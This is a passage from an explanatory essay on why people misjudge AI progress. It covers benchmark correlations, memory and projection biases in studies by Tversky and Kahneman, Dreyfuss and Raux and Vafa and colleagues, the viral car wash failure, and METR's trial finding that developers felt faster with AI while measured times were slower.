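The mix of tasks a person tries also changes with experience, and this can hide progress because people stick to the kinds of tasks that went well. A user whose first model failed at spreadsheets may never give the next one a spreadsheet, and so will not see that it has improved at them.

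### If abilities rise together

If every ability improved at about the same pace, a user could learn the trend from almost any three tasks. Some good evidence suggests they do. Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

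In Epoch AI's data, a single "general ability" score could account for about half of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed five benchmarks and 19 models and put the share at 90 percent, well above the 40 to 60 percent typical of intelligence tests in people. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) likewise found that different systems had similar strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level. They were strongest in general knowledge, language and social understanding, and their weakest abilities included planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight.

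A user who finds a new model better at three varied tasks therefore has fair grounds for thinking it better at most others. But those three tasks are not good evidence of how large the improvement is elsewhere. If scores on the five flat task types in the table had each risen by one point, the newer model would be better at all ten types, but the lettings agent would see a gain of one point where the programmer saw 40.

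The correlations would also look weaker to someone comparing this year's model with last year's. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Krakauer therefore split the models by period, using four benchmarks. The general score accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The last group had only four models, too few to confirm the drop statistically. If the drop is real, abilities were moving together more closely in 2023 than they have since.

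Benchmarks also cover only tasks that somebody has found a way to score. High correlations between scores on mathematics, coding and science questions are weak evidence of whether an assistant can learn a client's preferences.

A small sample is a safer guide if the correlations have a deep cause. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything, and a "contingent" world, in which separate abilities rise together because developers put money and work into each. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because developers are spending heavily on specialised training data, but calls the evidence from the Claude pattern weak. Earlier studies also disagree. *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found a single factor behind model scores and another that found three.

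If AI progress depends on which tasks developers choose to train for, performance on a task they have neglected may not improve at all. Someone who uses AI mostly for that task could see no progress for years while benchmark scores climb, then a sudden improvement when a company decides the task is worth the money.

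## What people remember and infer from successes and failures

A user with a current model and a well-chosen mix of tasks satisfies premises 1 and 2, but still has to turn a few hundred answers into an opinion. Hardly anyone keeps a tally, so people rely on the answers they happen to remember and use them to guess how the model would do on questions they have never asked it. Premise 3 requires them to remember and guess accurately. It also requires them to judge correctly how much time a tool saves, which they can check only by timing their work.

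### Failures come to mind first

Someone estimating how often a chatbot makes mistakes will probably start by recalling mistakes it made. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. For instance, a person might estimate the local divorce rate by recalling divorces among friends. The shortcut usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

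Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as words that start with K. But it is much easier to think of words that start with K, like "kitchen", than words with K third, like "ask", and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Their median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third, the reverse of the true ratio for K. In another version, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

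Hearing about something often can also make examples of it easy to recall. In a 1978 study that Read the Sequences' *Availability* summarises, people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought that homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people talk about murders more than suicides.

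AI tools probably get the same treatment. Nobody tells a colleague that the chatbot has tidied up another email correctly, but if it wished a bereaved tenant a happy anniversary, the whole office would hear about it. Suppose the lettings agent sends a chatbot 400 requests in a year and it gets 8 of them wrong, an error rate of 2 percent. Suppose also that each failure is ten times as likely to come to mind as each success. Then the share of failures among the answers that the agent recalls is

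(8 × 10) / (8 × 10 + 392 × 1) = 80 / 472 ≈ 17 percent

In general, if the true error rate is *p* and a failure is *k* times as likely to come to mind as a success, the remembered error rate is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). The effect on the agent's view of progress depends on whether *k* changes. The table continues the example into a second year, in which the chatbot makes half as many mistakes.

| 400 requests | True error rate | Remembered error rate |
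|---|---|---|
| Year 1: 8 failures, *k* = 10 | 2% | 17% |
| Year 2: 4 failures, *k* = 10 | 1% | 9% |
| Year 2: 4 failures, *k* = 20 | 1% | 17% |
| Year 1 again, but the agent notices only 1 of the 8 failures, *k* = 10 | 2% | 2% |

If *k* stays the same, the agent greatly underrates the chatbot but can still tell that it has improved. If failures become more striking as they become rarer, so that *k* doubles while the errors halve, the agent remembers no improvement. In the last row, the agent gets the error rate almost exactly right because two large mistakes cancel out.

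The factor of ten is invented. Tversky and Kahneman tested people with questions about letters and similar puzzles, so applying their heuristic to chatbots is an extrapolation. To test it directly, researchers could log everything a group of people asked an AI tool over several months, mark each answer right or wrong, and then ask the users how often the tool had been wrong.

Experience can also overstate a model's weaknesses even when memory plays no part. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* represents a model's knowledge as scattered points with gaps of different sizes between them, where a task in a wide gap is more likely to go wrong. Users land in wide gaps more often than narrow ones because wide gaps take up more room. Similarly, if the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes, the average gap is 10 minutes, but a passenger who arrives at a random time has a three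 in four chance of landing in a 15-minute gap. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox, and the paper concludes from it that users are "statistically overexposed" to a model's weaknesses. This overexposure is relative to what the average gap would suggest, and an evaluator who drew tasks at random would land in wide gaps just as often.

### Strawberries and car washes

Many of the failures people remember come from strangers' requests rather than their own. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) gives the well-known example of ChatGPT, which in its early years passed an MBA operations management course but could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Language models take in text as chunks of several letters, which makes spelling hard for them, but people expect anyone who can pass an MBA course to be able to spell.

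The best-known AI failure of 2026 involved a question about a car wash. A typical version put the car wash 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to get the car washed. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, chatbots frequently recommended walking, and one explained that starting the car and finding a space would take longer. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* reported that the failure had persuaded many people that machines won't take all of their jobs.

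A viral screenshot is almost useless as evidence of how often a model fails. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users asked it one question a week, and it gave an absurd answer to one question in a million, people would have about 900 absurd answers to post each week. A model that failed a hundred times as often would produce 90,000, but someone scrolling through social media would see only the funniest few in either case. The number of funny failures in a person's feed depends on how many people are looking for them and how funny the failures are.

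Viral successes are selected in the same way. Someone who posts an app that an agent built in one attempt has little reason to post the failed attempts. When an AI system proves a famous theorem, the news reaches people who will never see a list of the conjectures it failed to settle. A person who follows AI developers online may therefore remember mostly successes, and a person who follows sceptics mostly failures, though both use the same chatbot.

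Unlike most viral failures, the car wash failure spread with the question as well as the answer, so anyone could put the question to a chatbot. Researchers have since done so many times under controlled conditions.

### Why an easy mistake looks so damning

People also draw conclusions from the failures they remember, and they seem to draw stronger ones when the question was easy than when it was hard. This is good reasoning about people. Suppose a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils get an easy sum right 99 percent of the time and weak pupils 90 percent. On a hard problem, strong pupils succeed 40 percent of the time and weak pupils 10 percent. If the pupil gets the easy sum wrong, the chance that they are strong falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, but if they get the hard problem wrong, it falls only to 40 percent.

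| What the new pupil does | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Gets the easy sum right | 52% |
| Gets the easy sum wrong | 9% |
| Gets the hard problem right | 80% |
| Gets the hard problem wrong | 40% |

A wrong answer to an easy sum strongly suggests that a pupil is weak, because strong pupils almost never give one, and a right answer to a hard problem strongly suggests that a pupil is strong, because weak pupils rarely manage it. A teacher learns little from a right answer to an easy sum or a wrong answer to a hard problem. These inferences depend on strong and weak pupils finding the same things hard.

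Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people reason about AI in the same way, even though what is hard for people need not be hard for AI. They call this human projection. In their model, the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI system is

*λ* × (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) × (difficulty for the AI)

where *λ* is the degree of projection. At *λ* = 0 the person knows exactly what the AI finds hard, and at *λ* = 1 the person assumes that it finds hard whatever people find hard.

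To test this, the researchers needed tasks on which the two kinds of difficulty differed. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard each was by the share of adult volunteers who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-3.5 at the time. ChatGPT got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the average person. But unlike any human test-taker, it got about a fifth of the problems wrong almost regardless of how hard people found them.

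In the first experiment, 911 people each solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. Those judging ChatGPT gave it an 80 percent chance on average, very close to its actual accuracy. But they expected it to get about 90 percent of the easiest problems right and about 65 percent of the hardest, when its accuracy was roughly the same on both. Those judging a person expected a much steeper fall, from about 85 percent to 30. So people partly assumed that problems hard for humans would also be hard for ChatGPT.

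The researchers then showed people one of the agent's results, on either a very easy or a very hard problem, and asked them to reconsider their prediction for a different problem. As the argument about pupils suggests, a success raised people's confidence more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. Based on the slopes Dreyfuss and Raux report, a success by ChatGPT on a hard problem raised confidence by about 13 percentage points more than one on an easy problem, while a failure on an easy problem lowered it by only about 5 points more than one on a hard problem. The gap between the easy and hard problems was somewhat smaller for failures, which explains part of the difference. In this experiment, human projection therefore made impressive successes more misleading than silly mistakes. Someone who heard that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and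 concluded that it must be able to handle a tenancy dispute would be making the same inference.

The second experiment gave participants more evidence, since that might help them learn better. They assigned each of 60 problems, half marked blue and half green, to either a person or an AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. People got 78 percent of the blue problems and 23 percent of the green ones right, while the AI got 66 percent of both right, so the best strategy was to give the AI only the green problems. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each colour.

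In one experiment, 59 participants used an AI named Morgan that typed out its answers as popular chatbots do, and another 58 used the AI under the name "the black box". At the end, 34 percent of the Morgan group gave the AI every problem, compared with 15 percent of the black box group. The best plan was chosen by 55 percent of the Morgan group and 73 percent of the black box group. These groups were small. In an earlier, larger run, the black box also led fewer people to hand over everything, but it did not lead more of them to the best plan. The researchers attributed this to participants misjudging which problems were hard for people, and in the second run they labelled the blue problems as grade school and the green ones as high school.

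Giving Morgan all 20 final problems was also a small mistake. At the success rates above, that would get about 13.2 of them right, compared with 14.4 for the best plan. Giving them all to people, on the reasoning that a machine that fails a grade-school sum can't be any good at harder ones, would get about 10.1 right.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's theoretical model, someone who projects completely never settles on using AI for just one of the two kinds of task, because any result on one kind changes their view of the AI's general ability, and so of how it would do on the other. If the AI improves over time, such a person adopts it later than they should and then uses it for too much. If people form opinions about progress in the same way, an AI that improves steadily will seem useless to them for a long time and then suddenly useful.

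The third experiment took place outside the laboratory, with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that matches each question to an answer staff have checked. The answers are sound, but Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one the parent asked. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers and then two useless ones. For 451 of them, the useless answers were mistakes a reasonable person might make, such as replying to a question about the best brand of car seat with advice on where in the car to install one. The other 454 saw mistakes that were stranger but no more useless, such as replying with a comparison of baby food brands.

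People's confidence in Dewey fell 80 percent more after the strange mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75 percent more. At the end they could choose a link to Dewey or to a library of articles. Of those who had seen the strange mistakes, 39 percent chose Dewey, compared with 49 percent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of those who had seen the strange mistakes used Dewey, compared with 3.3 percent of the others. That is about 6 people against 15, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

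Dewey matches questions using a measure of textual similarity that differs from human judgment. A strange mistake therefore doesn't show that it is worse at its job, any more than a reasonable one does. Users rate most of its answers as useful.

Most users know very little about how an AI system works or what its makers trained it on, so how a person would do is a natural starting point, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not call human projection irrational. Someone who refused to generalise at all would have to learn about each task separately, which could take years. Projection lets people form an opinion quickly, and how good that opinion is depends on how closely the tasks that are difficult for the AI match those that are difficult for people.

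### Guessing the next answer from the last one

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference without assuming that people think in terms of difficulty. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task, including law, economics and logic puzzles. They use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule by which people go from seeing one answer to a belief about another.

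When the researchers picked two questions at random, seeing a model's answer to one usually did not change what people expected on the other, so the researchers had to search for pairs that did have an effect. People who learned that a model had correctly answered a question about a television sitcom, for instance, reasonably did not change their expectations about its arithmetic. Wrong answers were more likely to change people's minds than right ones. In a statistical model fitted to the responses, the estimated chance of a change was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. For example, a correct answer to a simple question about colours did not make people expect a correct answer in chemistry, but a wrong one made them doubt it.

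These beliefs matter because people decide what to use a model for. The usual way to score a model is to fix the questions in advance. Write *t*(*x*) = 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *p*(*x*) be the share of questions that are of type *x*. The model's score is then

Σ *p*(*x*) × *t*(*x*)

A model that answers correctly everything that its rival does, and more besides, can never score lower on this measure. But in real use people choose the questions, and they choose them according to what they think the model can do. Let *h*(*x* | *f*) be the share of questions of type *x* that people give to model *f*. The performance they experience is

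Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*)

When people choose a model's tasks based on what they infer about its abilities, the more capable model can make more mistakes. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but gets single-variable calculus wrong. A person would never have B's profile, since students learn single-variable calculus first. After trying both models a little, a user may correctly decide that A is good only for arithmetic and wrongly decide that B can do all mathematics. If the user then gives A 100 arithmetic questions and B 100 questions of each kind, A makes no mistakes, while B gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

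Somebody who upgraded from A to B would see the success rate fall from 100 percent to 67 percent and might well conclude that the new model was worse, though B is at least as good on every question and has done twice as much correct work. The user's mistake is to give B single-variable calculus, which is tempting because B can do something harder.

Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pair of models in which one is better than the other on every question, provided that neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof only shows that some way of choosing questions would produce the reversal. To see whether people's actual beliefs come close to producing it, the researchers scored eight models on how well people's predictions would match the models' answers, for users with different attitudes to risk. A user who requires a 50 percent chance of success before giving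 a model a question minds trusting a wrong answer as much as passing up a right one. A user who requires 99 percent minds trusting a wrong answer 99 times as much as passing up a right one.

| Model | User who needs 50% confidence | User who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

The models' ranking reverses between the two columns. GPT-4, by far the most capable of the four, matched people's expectations best when mistakes were minor and worst when they were serious, because its successes led people to trust it where it failed. The models differ clearly in the first column, but scores in the second range only from 0.379 to 0.392. The scores are estimates from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and they rely on a fitted statistical model for people's beliefs, so the reversal for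 cautious users is suggestive at best.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model in which a worker decides how much effort to put into checking and improving an AI's output. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI always improves their joint results. If the worker overrates it, then over some range a more capable AI makes the results worse, because the worker reduces effort faster than the AI improves. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from a better one, though more slowly. So people who underrate AI tools can expect to see at least some of the progress in their own results, while people who overrate them may see none for a while.

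### Do people still judge AI this way?

The AI models in these experiments are all old now. Systems that get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad would presumably solve the 414 school problems easily, and ChatGPT's flat 82 percent applies only to the GPT-3.5 of August 2023. But the findings about inference are about people, who change more slowly than AI models. People may still learn from experience, and by 2026 they have had far more chance to notice how oddly AI systems can fail than they had in 2023.

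Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a closely related idea and got a different result. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Each person saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

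People who had seen more errors bid less, as expected. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But it hardly mattered which diagrams the tool got wrong. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The bids also fell surprisingly little, by less than a quarter when the tool failed five times as often. The bid that maximizes expected earnings is the chance of success multiplied by 50 cents, so for participants bidding that way, these bids imply expected success rates of 54, 48 and 42 percent. The tool had succeeded on 90, 70 and 50 percent of the diagrams they watched. Participants had to write their own instructions in the second part, though, and some of them may have doubted their own skill more than the tool.

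The results do not disprove human projection. In a questionnaire by Anthis and colleagues, errors on simple diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI's usefulness significantly more than errors on complex ones. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also reacted more strongly. After five errors, they bid significantly less if the errors had been on simple diagrams. This was an exploratory finding in a subgroup, but it fits the idea that people project less as they become used to AI.

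The experiments also differed in how many results they showed people. Dreyfuss and Raux showed a single result on a mathematics problem, while Anthis and colleagues showed ten results in order of difficulty, or nearly so, followed by a summary. This made it easy to see that the tool failed at one end of the range. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly, just as they don't fault a calculator for being unable to write a letter. If they are right, the problem comes from failures whose pattern is hard to see, and most users don't see a chatbot's failures arranged by difficulty.

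Older research on simpler software found a harsher reaction. According to a summary by Anthis and colleagues, people stop using an algorithm after seeing even minor mistakes and punish it more severely than they would a human adviser, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. Other studies they summarise found the opposite, with people trusting algorithms over human judgement or following them too readily. It is unclear how much of either applies to chatbots. Many of the studies involved a program that made a single recommendation, such as whether a product was faulty, whereas a chatbot user can ask again, rephrase or correct the answer.

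People might judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's partly because they expect more of the machine. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and guess how well either another person or an AI system had done on the same questions. Without any feedback, they expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 questions and another person to beat it by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less than a person's across subjects as different as art history and video games. Other participants, who learned the true score after each set, adjusted their guesses quickly over the first four to six sets and only slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 of a question higher than people with similar scores.

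Feedback therefore worked, but it worked on a narrow question with an exact answer after every round. Ordinary use provides nothing like it.

A single experience can have limited effects on people's wider views of AI. In April 2023, when many people had barely tried a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, gave some of 220 participants a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5. Those who had the conversation feared that chatbot less, enjoyed it more and took a more critical view of its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in concrete uses such as medicine, but their fear of it in more abstract areas and their hopes for what it might do for society did not change. Many pairs of questions in Vafa and colleagues' data also had no effect on each other. Together, these results suggest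 that one chat is unlikely to settle anyone's view of AI. People in the first two experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux were generalising within school mathematics, which is a much smaller step than generalising from one chat to AI as a whole.

None of these experiments tests the availability heuristic directly. All of them measured people's beliefs soon after they had seen the answers, when both the successes and the failures were still fresh in their memory.

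### When a shocking failure is good evidence

Someone who hears about the car wash may be right to trust chatbots less, because rare failures matter more than average performance for some purposes. If a bank's software once paid a customer's rent to a stranger, few people would be reassured to learn that it had handled the other 399 payments correctly.

How much a failure should count depends partly on what people claimed beforehand. A single failure refutes a claim that a system never makes that kind of mistake, and it can cast serious doubt on a claim about rates. Suppose a company says its assistant goes wrong once in 10,000 requests, and a customer gets a wrong answer within the first 50. If the company were right, the chance of that would be about 0.5 percent, so the customer has good grounds for doubt, as long as these really were the customer's first 50 requests. The same answer in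 a stranger's screenshot would not be grounds for doubt, because a system with that error rate would produce thousands of wrong answers among millions of users.

The other way to tell a chance error from a consistent one is to repeat the question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question twenty times with no other instructions, and it never answered correctly. If it had been right one time in seven, there would have been less than a 5% chance of twenty failures in a row. So the screenshots accurately showed people that this model reliably got the question wrong.

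Jo then tried changing the instructions around the question. Telling the model what role to play made no difference. Telling it about the user's car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30 percent. Telling it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised the rate to 85 percent. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with those step-by-step instructions alone. But when the same instructions sat inside a long prompt of the kind a commercial product might use, it was right between 0 and 30 percent of the time.

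The failure is weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge, because it could give the right answer when the prompt made it spell out the goal first. It does show fairly well what most people would get, since they type the question without a structured reasoning framework, so the bare question is the right test for someone choosing a chatbot for their parents.

A failure is also more informative about tasks that resemble it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions with the same structure as the original car wash question. Each asked for a plan or calculation that could not work for an obvious practical reason, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and refused to go along with it 54.8 percent of the time, and eight of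 the twelve did so less than 30 percent of the time. The models did worse on questions that contained more irrelevant numbers. Some models often noticed the problem and produced the plan anyway.

The car wash was therefore an example of a general weakness. Anyone who uses a chatbot to plan deliveries or events has reason to check for requirements that the request doesn't mention, since missing one can ruin a plan even when the arithmetic is correct. The figures don't measure how often such plans go wrong, though. To expose the weakness, Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those that were too easy for it. Real requests would contain far fewer traps.

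Even a repeatable failure on a relevant task is evidence of a model's level of ability, not of a trend. Measuring the trend requires asking successive models the same questions, which people rarely do in response to a viral joke. Wu and colleagues did test some neighbouring versions, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the trap 44.5 percent of the time and its successor 54.8 percent, while GPT-5.4 avoided it 41.2 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5 percent. Someone who tried one trick question on each new version and kept getting a silly answer would probably have missed both improvements.

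## Felt and measured speed in controlled experiments

A programmer who finishes a job with an AI agent at four o'clock might think it would have taken until six without the agent. The six o'clock estimate is a guess, and few people even time the work they do with the agent. Premise 3 holds only if that guess is roughly right, since people who use AI for work tend to judge it by the time they think it saves.

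Testing such guesses requires a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get the treatment. Without random assignment, people would use AI for the jobs that suit it, and nobody could tell whether those jobs went quickly because of the AI or because they were easy. A trial can measure the speed gain, or how much less time given tasks take with AI than without it, and researchers can compare that with what the participants believed.

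### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial of this kind at METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects, which were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years.

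Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up any that looked longer than about two hours. They then estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, METR randomly decided, nearly always by a simulated coin toss, whether the developer could use AI on that task. The order matters because a developer who already knew that AI was allowed might have chosen different tasks or split the work into smaller pieces.

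The developers completed 246 tasks. On 136 they could use any AI tool they liked, or none, and on the other 110 they could not use generative AI. Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers recorded their own active working time, including any time spent on corrections after review. They also recorded their screens, which let METR check the reports. On the tasks where the two could be compared, the self-reported times gave almost the same result as the length of the recordings.

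The effect that METR wanted to measure is

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

An *S* of −50 percent would mean that tasks took half as long when developers could use AI, and an *S* of 100 percent that they took twice as long. The speed gain is therefore *S* with its sign reversed. Since some tasks are much bigger than others, Becker and colleagues used the developers' advance estimates to adjust for size, with the equation

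log *T*ᵢ = *α* + *β* × AIᵢ + *δ* × log *T̂*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

Here *T*ᵢ is the time task *i* took, AIᵢ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *T̂*ᵢ is the time the developer had expected the task to take without AI, and *ε*ᵢ covers everything else. The effect *S* is e^*β* − 1. A simple comparison of average times shows a slowdown of 34 percent. Adjusting for expected time reduces this to 19 percent, because chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

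| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent more time. The experts' forecasts were even less accurate than the developers' estimates, although the experts had a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy. However, the experts were relying only on their general beliefs about AI, while the developers had done the work.

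The developers' estimates after the study come from one question in an exit survey, which asked how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. An answer of 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 meant twice as slow, and 1 meant no difference. METR held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after each developer's last task, so the answers depend on memory as well as on how the work felt at the time.

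The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, even though they had recorded their task times themselves. Their forecasts of individual task times were fairly good, correlating with the actual times at 0.59 when they worked without AI and 0.64 when they could use it. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a time saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

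A single developer could hardly have detected this slowdown, even with a perfect diary. The 16 developers averaged about 15 tasks each, and no two tasks were alike. If one developer's times vary as much as those in the whole trial, a confidence interval based on a sixteenth of the tasks is four times as wide as the trial's on a logarithmic scale. For a developer whom AI slows by 19 percent, 15 timed tasks randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI would typically give an interval from about 36 percent less time to 121 percent more, which is too wide to show whether AI was helping.

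### Where the time went

METR labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that passed its quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the AI (about 4 percent of their time), and checked and cleaned up its output (about 9 percent). They also spent somewhat more time with nothing happening on the screen. One developer said he used Twitter while waiting. METR labelled shorter recordings first, so the shares could be different for long tasks.

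Becker and colleagues also considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism. They could stop using AI at any time, so they may have kept using it because they thought it was helping. Another was how well they knew their projects. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done many times, and helped most with unfamiliar ones. One developer, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

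The projects were also so large and complex that the AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code. Its work was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the changes it suggested in Cursor, and all said they had to modify its code. Finally, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd line of code had to stay to handle older data.

The evidence on ten other explanations was unclear. For example, some developers said the trial had led them to use AI more than was sensible. They may have done more work on each task when AI was available, since they wrote 47 percent more code per hour of forecast time, but this difference could be due to chance. They may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. More than two thirds kept using Cursor after the study, so they presumably saw some benefit in it.

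Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six. For instance, the developers mostly used models that were then at the frontier, and reviewers of the recordings found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 tasks. Becker and colleagues call the whole analysis speculative, because each comparison uses only part of an already small set of tasks.

### A participant's account

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, wrote about the trial on domenic.me. He maintains jsdom, a program that recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript. He spent 31 hours on 19 tasks over weekends in March and April 2025, and was allowed to use AI on nine of them.

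Denicola had expected one of the AI tasks to take 30 minutes and another an hour, but both took more than four hours. He wondered whether METR had been unlucky, though his other estimates had also been wrong, in both directions. Without AI, he had fixed a bug in 6 minutes instead of 20 and spent 90 minutes on a job he had expected to take 60. He decided to trust the statistics over his own cases.

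His account also shows how people can lose time without feeling that they wasted it. The agent kept ignoring the project's style, so he checked its work and refined his instructions until it wrote three or four tests in a row without a mistake. Then it would go wrong in some bizarre way and he would have to start a new session. Getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible became a game, which he enjoyed more than writing near-identical tests by hand, though he didn't think it was faster.

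Denicola called AI "a drag on velocity, while subjectively feeling like a speedup". He wrote this after METR had published its result, which may have coloured his memory, but he had also reread the reports he wrote after each task and noticed how much stumbling they described. He adds that the study's screen recording kept him from getting distracted, so his work without AI may have gone faster than it would have on an ordinary weekend.

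### Simple tasks and a chatbot

The developers in METR's study did difficult work that they knew well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), led from Stanford University, covers tasks that almost anyone can do in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or explaining how to boil an egg. The 24 tasks were of 12 kinds, each with an easy and a harder version, such as naming one Olympic medallist and naming five. The three preregistered studies had 2,691 participants in all. The AI was a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old by then.

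The researchers defined two illusions. Let *t*ₕ be the average time people take to do a task alone and *t*ₐ the average time they take with AI, and let *t̂*ₕ and *t̂*ₐ be the times people predict. There is a speedup illusion if

*t̂*ₕ − *t̂*ₐ > *t*ₕ − *t*ₐ

which means that people expect AI to save more time than it does. The offloading illusion is the same inequality with effort in place of time. To measure effort, the researchers used a version of the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was, here from 1 to 7.

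| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Effort reported afterwards | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People predicted their unaided time well, but tasks with AI took them twice as long as predicted. They accurately predicted how easy the work would be with AI but overestimated how hard it would be without it. The measured time saving of 7.5 seconds is small enough to be due to chance.

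AI sped up some tasks and slowed others. It cut the time for a five-sentence product review by 89 seconds, but people who used it to name the colour that white and black make took 35 seconds longer. Across the easy versions, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without.

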